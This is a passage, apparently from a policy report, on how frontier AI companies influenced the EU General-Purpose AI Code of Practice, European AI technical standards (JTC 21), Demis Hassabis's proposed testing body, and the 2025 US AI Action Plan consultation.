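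In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the process. The two groups reported that the provider workshops had included fifteen US companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and several European ones such as Mistral. The roughly 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops, and the groups' sources said they never received the promised minutes.

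Most participants in the working groups could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting. They had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, and the AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which defends freedom of expression, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

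Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other organisations did outnumber the developers, but the developers had more direct time with the people writing the text.

The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any favouritism in Kroet (2025), *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, saying that all participants had an equal chance to contribute and used "the same channels". This can't be right, because the Commission had announced workshops for providers only. The European Commission's own account of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, contains a better defence, which is that providers are the code's "main addressees". The AI Act also lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up a code, and gives civil society only a supporting role. Jimmy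 Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not required the Office to include civil society.

The companies have to carry out the duties and can tell whether they are workable, which is a good practical argument for consulting them closely. The first draft would have required the safety report that a developer sends to the AI Office to match the one it used internally to decide on a release. Some respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving any research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs agreed and dropped the requirement. But they published the objection in the next draft, without naming who made it, and nothing in it needed to be secret. Companies may have to discuss security weaknesses or unreleased models in private, which would justify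 some closed sessions but not the failure to circulate minutes.

Two further complaints concern the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process, whose role outsiders could hardly see. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultancies' work included reviewing or summarising written comments. The lead firm, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while doing this work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a problem for democratic legitimacy. By June the two groups were planning a complaint to the European Ombudswoman, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

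The other complaint is about the final weeks, when the Commission reportedly gave a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote this in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, which makes the claim somewhat more credible, but the article is an opinion piece and doesn't say which companies saw the text. If the claim is correct, it is more serious than the extra workshops, because only the favoured companies could have objected to this text before it became final, whereas everyone could read and respond to the first three drafts.

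### How discrimination left the list of systemic risks

The code lists the systemic risks that a developer must always examine. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". Signatories "may" identify others, such as mass invasions of privacy.

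The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) kept discrimination on the compulsory list. That list now had five entries because automated AI research had become part of "loss of human oversight". Privacy and other fundamental rights went into a separate list of "additional risks for consideration". Critics objected to this hierarchy, although the wording was slightly firmer than before: signatories now had to "commit to considering" these risks.

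Google and Microsoft then asked EU member states, in confidential papers, to make assessing the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination optional as well. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later saw the papers and concluded from their identical wording that the two competitors had coordinated. The companies may instead have copied the passage from a trade association, but that would still make it a joint request.

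In the third draft, discrimination moved to the optional list. A developer would have to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Van der Geest pointed out that developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

The change also has a legal explanation. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A crude model trained on biased data can also reject job applicants unfairly, so one can argue that discrimination isn't specific to advanced models. The second draft had attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities" rather than its capabilities. The civil liberties group CDT called this reading too narrow in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), because the Act's introductory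 text explicitly gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Unlike a crude model, a widely used one can also spread the same bias to thousands of employers at once.

The chairs wrote in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) that the provisions of the Act had principally guided them. That is compatible with the legal explanation, but Google and Microsoft also made a legal argument in their papers, that the code went beyond the scope of the Act. Both companies got the change they requested, but it is unknown whether the chairs would have made it anyway. A legislative footprint, which is a published record linking outside requests to changes in the text, might have settled the question, but there was none.

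Two weeks after the third draft, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that they expressed "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the Act. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the law through Parliament, was among them. The final code did not restore the entry. It requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. However, it tells them to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

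Birhane and colleagues say that the code was "diluted at each stage" until human rights protections became optional. The third draft weakened the second draft's treatment of discrimination. The public learned of the two companies' request in late April, about seven weeks after the chairs granted it.

### Who tests the models

The rules on outside testing changed earlier, and the chairs explained why. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk but does not require outsiders to take part. The first draft of the code added that requirement, committing signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", and suggested the AI Office and other third parties as testers.

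In the second draft, signatories committed to "having qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment". This commitment applied only if a developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. A developer that searched in good faith but found no qualified assessor could rely on its own staff and explain why.

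A company would need outside assessors for the risk of cyberattacks if it built a model that could find and exploit software flaws much better than any model on sale in Europe. If it instead released a cheaper version of an existing model with the same abilities and safeguards, its own tests would be enough.

The chairs gave their reasons in a note below the text. Some respondents had wanted stricter rules, and others had wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers "in particular" worried that there were too few competent assessors, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could turn into a system of official approval before release. The chairs therefore limited when the duty applied and made clear that companies could reject an assessor's recommendations. They also added safeguards less favorable to providers, requiring assessors to be sufficiently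 independent and companies that disagreed with them to say so in their reports to the AI Office.

The final code still requires companies to use independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe or the company searches properly and finds nobody qualified. In 2023, Microsoft wanted all references to independent experts removed from the law. The code's drafters resisted that position but made the duty much narrower than in the first draft.

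This is a better example of open bargaining than the treatment of discrimination. The chairs attributed the main objections to providers as a group and described how they had dealt with those objections, so opponents could respond before the next draft. They did not say which provider had made which objection, so a company could praise outside testing in public and argue against it in a workshop without readers of the draft knowing.

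### Who signed

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. The same day, the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe) said in *AI Act* (2025) that the code still imposed a "disproportionate burden". A day later, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* (2025).

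Most of the large developers then signed the code. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the signatories named in EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025), and OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

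Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta had already announced in February that it would not sign, while Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes.

These threats mattered because the Commission wanted well-known companies to sign the code. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without those companies the code would be "a joke", and expected the drafters to give them just enough to get them to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was in a stronger position than it realised. It could give the code general validity by a formal legal act whether or not companies signed, and every company selling models in Europe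 would have to comply with the AI Act anyway.

The duties on model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion, while California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Meta, which did not sign the code, faces the same fines as the companies that did.

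### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several EU digital laws. Part of it would postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in stages from August 2026. The rules would instead apply to uses such as screening job applicants by December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products by August 2028. The proposal did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which already applied.

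In an April 2025 letter to the Commission, the US mission to the EU criticised the draft code and, according to press reports cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, pushed for a pause in implementing the Act. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Earlier that year, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had argued that Europe's key problem was a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI rather than regulation.

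The Commission's proposal largely met the request on high-risk systems but did not meet the one on models. Its stated reason was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. That was true, and it would have been a reason for some delay even without lobbying.

Campaigners have looked for closer links between industry's requests and the results. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* compares industry papers with the planned changes. One example is a request to narrow what counts as personal data from DigitalEurope, a trade association that includes all the largest technology companies. This is useful evidence on data protection law, but it does not show who obtained the delay to the AI Act. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) argues that the wider programme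 is likely to benefit business interests. It probably will, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard that is not enough to show capture. The July letter is better evidence on the timetable, because the companies signed and published it four months before the Commission's proposal.

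## Who writes the technical standards

The Commission said it delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, produce those standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The EU has long used such standards for product safety, for instance to limit how easily a toy catches fire. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation of the committee that writes the AI standards, cites researchers who say that with the AI Act the EU is using standards for the first time to show that companies respect fundamental rights.

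The standards now in preparation cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not general-purpose models. They still matter to frontier developers because other companies build such software on the developers' models, and because the code of practice is meant to last only until standards for the models themselves exist.

### How a standard gains legal force

The Commission starts the process with a formal request. It sent one for AI in 2023 and a revised one in 2025. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), where experts draft each standard in working groups. In each country, a "mirror committee" of the national standards body decides its delegation's position. The finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote, and then normally to a second, formal vote.

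The Commission then checks the text against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a company following this harmonised standard complies with the duties the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but must then show that its method is good enough. The European Parliament or a member state can object after publication, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

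The first AI standard to get through this process was EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must run. The draft failed to win the required approval in a public enquiry that closed in January 2026, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported. A formal vote closed in June, and the Commission cited the standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that companies that follow the standard are now presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act.

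### From a legal duty to a testable clause

Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level, which the Act does not define. The draft standard on risk management, EN 18228, turns this duty into steps that an inspector can check. A provider has to write down objective criteria for acceptable risk, test the system against them and reduce any risk that does not meet them. According to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, the draft also ranks safer design first among the remedies, followed by protective measures and then information and training for users. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider may not sell the system.

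Suppose a company sells a tool that shortlists 20 percent of male applicants and 15 percent of female applicants. The company's written criterion is that the lower rate must be at least 80 percent of the higher one. Here it is 75 percent, so the tool fails. The company first has to try changing the design, perhaps by removing a feature that penalises career breaks. If that isn't enough, it can add human review of rejected applications. It can't print a warning in the manual and leave the tool as it is.

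But a competitor that had set its criterion at 70 percent could sell the same tool unchanged, unless another law stopped it. The draft requires criteria but sets no level of acceptable risk (Institute for Standardization of Serbia, *naSRPS EN 18228:2026*, 2026). Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

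Engineers have no special authority to decide how much discrimination is acceptable, so leaving a numerical limit out of the standard is defensible. According to the article *Standardised bias?*, a standards body can either settle such questions itself, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or look for a consensus that may not exist. EN 18228 leaves the choice to the company selling the product, at least until a regulator or court disagrees with what the company chose.

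### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts on JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others named in colleagues' posts or conference programmes. By January 2025 it had found 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

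This membership list was incomplete. The Commission put the total at more than 200 at the time, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) put it at over 300. The investigators saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to mention the committee online. That seems too confident, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a good reason to advertise a seat on the committee that interprets it.

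In January 2025 the European Commission told the investigators that industry still made up the majority of participants. But in February 2026 it cited a different picture to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A survey begun in March 2025 by JTC 21's inclusiveness group had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that only members can open, and the Commission did not explain who counted as independent. If freelance consultants did, that could explain much of the difference. The industry share in Corporate Europe Observatory's count falls from 55 to 38 percent without the 24 consultants.

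Few of the companies on the committee are frontier developers. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European firms, such as the electronics maker Philips. Nearly a quarter worked for US corporations, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM and two from Amazon. Google, with at least one current employee, is the only frontier developer that the investigation names on JTC 21. Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic, but they also sell their own AI products, so it would be a mistake to treat their engineers as delegates of those two companies.

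The evidence on national committees is firmer because some standards bodies publish their membership lists. Industry held 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch committee and more than half on the French one. On the British committee, which included Google and Meta, two of the 89 members came from civil society. These committees matter more than a head count of JTC 21 suggests because national delegations cast the votes there.

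A large company can also join the national body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen employees of one company sit in different national delegations and defend each other's comments.

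### The dispute over an international standard

The large technology companies did not always get what they wanted. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee said US companies had pushed for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, as its quality management standard. Companies that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 would then have had little new to do. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also the editor for the matching item in JTC 21.

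Some experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 dealt with how an organisation runs itself, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The Commission also found that the standard uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, while the Act uses it to mean risk to people's health, safety and rights. One expert warned that under the standard's definition, a company could have weighed harm to people against its own profit.

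JTC 21 went through the text line by line and wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. CEN's published draft included an annex comparing it with ISO/IEC 42001, and another on consulting people whose rights a system may affect. The second annex is only informative, so companies need not follow it. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some people suspected that the companies wanted the delay but offered no proof, and a company that sells worldwide has an ordinary reason to prefer one global standard.

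### Barriers and safeguards

Taking part requires time and money. Experts normally pay for their own travel and hotels, and national bodies charge membership fees. One participant from a nonprofit waited nine months for access to documents. Some company representatives have twenty years' experience in the field. Much of the groundwork happens in the international committees, which European civil society groups have no automatic right to join.

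Outsiders can see little of the drafting. CEN and CENELEC forbid members to circulate working documents outside the process, and under their code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting may not reveal who else took part. Consultants don't have to disclose their clients publicly. The public can read a draft once it reaches the public enquiry, but may have to pay for a copy. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the draft of EN 18228 from €173.40.

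The process also has safeguards. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standard-setting. ANEC, which represents consumers, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and ETUC, which represents workers, receives €366,000. The four organisations have no vote, but the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group. Heads of national delegations must present the position their committee agreed on, even if they work for a company such as Microsoft. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained that anyone in a member country can also comment in a public enquiry without joining the national standards body.

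As with the code of practice, the case for a large industry presence is mostly practical, since most people who can tell whether a proposed test would work are employed by companies. The Commission rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups because they would exclude anyone employed by an AI provider. The need for their expertise is a good reason to let these engineers take part, but a much weaker reason to hide whom they work for. The Commission also objected that disclosure could affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, but that concerns the organisations' income, not the quality of the standards.

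Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. The Commission argued that the public interest in reading the law did not extend to drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. A 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice requires access to harmonised standards that have become part of EU law, but the finished text does not show who asked for a clause or what the alternatives were. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in November 2026 (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviewed the standards properly, and suggested ways it could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

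### The cost of delay

Standards expert Adam Leon Smith blamed the slow progress on the complexity of the work, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and duties for which no international model existed. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on delayed AI standards if the public enquiry was positive. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The two bodies also planned a smaller drafting group for the most delayed texts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

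The omnibus became law in July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk duties to the dates the Commission had proposed. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) gives slow preparation by national authorities as a reason, besides the late standards. Delay in a technical committee therefore helped give companies about sixteen more months before the first of these duties applied, whether or not anyone intended it.

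### Voluntary standards in the United States

The nearest American counterpart is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department with no power to regulate AI companies. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework describes how to identify, measure and manage risks, and companies can choose whether to use it. NIST publishes drafts of its guidance for free and lets anyone comment, so its work is easier to follow than JTC 21's.

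Frontier developers deal more directly with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the institute test their major new models before and after release. That year the institute also launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits to work on testing methods. Both arrangements give the companies regular chances to influence which tests officials consider sound, mostly in conversations that leave less of a public record than a written comment.

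A voluntary standard can become binding, or nearly binding, when laws, courts or contracts rely on it. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with NIST's risk framework for generative AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use national and international standards. A court may treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and a government department can write one into a contract. OpenAI asked California to accept a federal safety agreement as compliance with state law, which would have had a similar effect. Outsiders who wait until a legislature adopts a standard may find that the companies settled its wording years earlier.

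### Demis Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a much more powerful organisation that would test frontier developers' models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. The developers would pay for it, and the federal government would oversee it. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community. Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials on the plan before publishing it, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

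At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body itself would choose the benchmarks that define a "frontier-class" model (essay text quoted in Hindustan Times, *‘Future is not yet written’*). If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

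Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block a release from the first day (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations).

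An obvious objection is that the companies would be paying their own examiner. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* points out that the plan exempts smaller models from start-ups and universities, and presents this as an answer to the charge of regulatory capture. The exemption addresses only Stigler's version of capture, in which large companies use rules to hold back small ones. It does nothing to prevent tests easy enough for every large developer to pass. The board's independent majority is a better safeguard, but its value depends on who appoints the members and whether they can work for a developer afterwards.

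The voluntary stage has a similar weakness, since a developer that expects a bad result can decline to be tested. Hassabis thinks companies will want the prestige of being tested, and perhaps they will. But he gave no date or measure for deciding when the tests are robust enough to become compulsory, and the companies being tested would have an interest in delaying that decision.

Foreign developers are another difficulty. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why they would submit to American approval. Access to the US market gives companies that sell there a strong incentive to comply, but it would do little to stop people from downloading a model that a Chinese laboratory had released for free.

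Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposed body |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mainly fees from brokerage firms | Frontier developers |
| Participation | Compulsory for almost all firms that deal with the public | Voluntary at first |
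| Board | More public than industry members | Majority of independent technical experts |
| Federal role | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Oversight, with details still to settle |
| Main sanction | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Later, no US release for a model that fails |

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without losing much income. The proposed body would depend on a handful of developers, and losing one could leave it short of money. FINRA also enforces rules on matters that regulators have understood for decades, such as whether a broker misled a client, while the new body would have to invent many of its tests.

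FINRA's powers also rest on a federal statute, and courts have limited them. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body may not use that kind of government power alone. A standards body that could keep a model off the American market would probably face the same legal challenge, unless a federal agency could review its decisions before they took effect.

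## The consultation on the US AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House invited the public to suggest federal AI policies, and it later published the responses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all responded, so readers can compare what these competing developers asked of the same officials in the same month.

President Trump ordered an AI action plan on 23 January, three days after returning to office, with a 180-day deadline. The consultation ran from 6 February to 15 March. On 24 April the government published 10,068 responses, which Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied in *The People Have Spoken*. The White House released the plan on 23 July.

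NITRD, a federal office for computing research, issued the *Request for Information* on behalf of the White House. The plan's stated goals were to sustain American dominance in AI and to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private companies. The request therefore leaned toward the companies, because developers that asked for lighter regulation were supporting one of the plan's stated goals.

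The process also became less open. The White House did not publish a draft of the plan, and the final text doesn't identify the comments behind its recommendations. The submissions from OpenAI and Google include a notice that the government may reuse their contents "without attribution".

### What the four developers wanted

OpenAI's (2025) first proposal was a voluntary partnership in which companies would work with the Commerce Department on risks and testing and, in return, receive protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. It cited California's SB 1047 as an example of such a law, although Newsom had vetoed that bill more than five months earlier. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, told reporters that avoiding "the state stuff" should be part of the incentive to join, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

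Suppose a state requires developers to publish a safety framework. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer might no longer have to do so if it joined a federal programme and let government scientists test whether its newest model could help with cyberattacks. The programme would impose no binding duties of its own. The proposal mentions federal technical standards, but the exemption does not depend on meeting them.

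Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models without offering a partnership in return. Meta also wanted preemption and complained of an "unworkable regulatory environment". Anthropic (2025) made no request about state laws.

| Issue | What the developers asked for | The plan of July 2025 |
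|---|---|---|
| State laws | OpenAI: preemption for companies in a voluntary federal partnership. Google and Meta: preemption. Anthropic: no request | Agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, but not to interfere with "prudent" laws |
| Export controls | Anthropic: tighter limits on chips. OpenAI: fewer limits for friendly countries. Google: lighter burdens on cloud companies. Meta: no controls on open models | Closer tracking of chips, new controls on parts for chipmaking machines, more AI exports to allies, support for open models |
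| Copyright | OpenAI and Google: keep it lawful to train on copyrighted works. Anthropic and Meta: the same, through a coalition | Nothing on training data |
| Energy | Anthropic: 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. OpenAI and Google: faster permits and more transmission lines | Faster permits, federal land for data centres and a stronger grid, with no target in gigawatts |
| Testing | Anthropic: government testing, compulsory if evidence shows critical risks. OpenAI and Google: voluntary testing | Government evaluations in partnership with developers, with no compulsory tests |

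The developers disagreed most about export controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Anthropic wanted parts of the rule tightened. It feared that smugglers would exploit a provision that let buyers in the middle tier order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move many more countries into the top one. Google, itself a cloud provider, objected that the rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. Meta, which gives its models away, argued that controls on open models would help China.

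Anthropic also asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China. The H20 is weaker than the H100 at initially training a model but very good at generating text, which newer training methods require. The government restricted it in April 2025, about a month after Anthropic's submission, but agreed in July to let sales resume. Members of Congress had also asked for the restriction, so Anthropic may have had little influence on either decision.

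Anthropic wrote that developers should have to test their models "if there is evidence" of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the staff and computers to gather such evidence. That request was more conditional than Carvão and colleagues suggest when they describe Anthropic as an advocate of mandatory evaluations. Google wanted voluntary evaluations and an international norm under which a developer's home government tests a model once and other countries accept the result. That would spare developers repeated tests, but the European Union would have to rely on American officials to examine most of the frontier models its citizens use.

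Three of the developers cited DeepSeek's R1 model in support of different requests. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released R1 for free in January, and it performed about as well as some leading American models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had been seeking before it became well known. Anthropic used R1 to argue for government testing, because it had found in its own evaluations that the model answered most questions about biological weapons even when the user's intent was plainly malicious.

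### A request that Anthropic did not make in its own name

Anthropic's submission does not mention copyright. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta belonged to AI Progress (2025), a coalition that submitted a separate response. The coalition asked the government to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use, the US legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It also opposed any compulsory licence fees, arguing that officials would have to distribute royalties for billions of works, many of them anonymous.

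Beyond copyright, the coalition urged policymakers to resist "undue regulatory burdens" on developers, including state legislation, and to prohibit governments from compelling companies to disclose their datasets or algorithms. In its own submission, Anthropic said the administration should encourage companies to share more about how they develop and test models. These positions are compatible, since encouraging disclosure differs from compelling it. But someone who read only Anthropic's submission would not have learned that its coalition opposed compulsory disclosure and burdensome state laws. The same problem arose with the trade associations in California.

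### What the plan adopted

After the White House released the plan, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* stated that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's response. OpenAI (2025) also welcomed the plan in an October letter. Some of the plan does match what the companies requested. For example, Anthropic had asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, and the plan gave the institute, by then renamed CAISI, the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. But OpenAI had proposed "reimagining" the institute, and Google wanted the institute's parent department to lead the same kind of work, so none of the three companies can claim sole credit for this part of the plan.

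The plan's energy provisions are weaker evidence of the companies' influence, even though they included much of what the companies wanted. Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take five gigawatts of power by 2027, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. OpenAI suggested exempting some AI infrastructure from lengthy environmental reviews, and the plan called for similar new exemptions for data centres. However, Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office and told agencies to speed up permits. The administration already favoured faster permitting, so the companies could at most have affected the details.

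The companies did not get what they wanted on copyright. All four developers supported a declaration that training is fair use, which would have cost the government no money. On the day of the launch, Trump said that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article a model learned from, but the written plan did not address the issue. Officials may have preferred to wait for the courts, which were then hearing several cases, or they may have been influenced by the number of artists and writers who had objected in the consultation.

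### How industry and civil society differed

Carvão and colleagues read 45 responses closely. Sixteen came from large technology companies, 5 from smaller ones, 4 from venture capital investors and their association, 6 from industry associations, 3 from companies outside technology, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They also used a Google language model to sort all 10,068 responses by type of author and by outlook. The model could assign each response up to two of six labels, such as "accelerationist", for those who want fast development with little regulation, or "safety advocate".

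In a trial, an OpenAI model's labels matched those of Google's model about 99 percent of the time for the type of author and about 85 percent of the time for outlook, though matching labels could still be wrong. Under the instructions, any emphasis on American leadership in a global contest counted as a sign of a "national security hawk". Since the government had asked how to keep America dominant, many people would have used that language simply to answer the question.

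After the researchers discarded 485 responses as off-topic or too vague, 16 remained from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "civil society". The last group is too mixed to show what advocacy groups think, because it includes private individuals, trade associations, PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase. The contrast between industry and civil society therefore rests mainly on the 45 responses that people read.

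Nearly all of industry wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Large companies sought a single set of rules, and investors feared that start-ups could not afford to comply with fifty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, by contrast, pointed out that state legislatures had begun to deal with questions of fairness. Advocacy groups also asked for measures that companies rarely mentioned, such as bias audits and ways for people to challenge an AI system's decisions about them.

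Companies disagreed on other matters. IBM and Microsoft argued that people would not adopt AI unless they trusted it, and favoured voluntary standards to build that trust. Andreessen Horowitz wanted government to punish people who misuse AI and leave developers alone until harm occurs. Only Anthropic and Intel made safety a central theme, and Intel did so only for hardware security.

Another 463 responses did not fit the six labels well enough to receive two of them. Most expressed deep hostility to generative AI, and many called the use of copyrighted work theft. Because people chose whether to reply, the full set of responses can't be a representative snapshot of American opinion, although Carvão and colleagues describe it as one. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied with how each government sought comments.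 In Australia, 36 percent of respondents were individuals and 24 percent were firms.

### Who supplies the evidence

Companies might gain influence through consultations by supplying most of the facts. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls it "information capture" when well-resourced companies submit so much technical material that officials and other groups cannot keep up. In November 2026, Sarah Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*.

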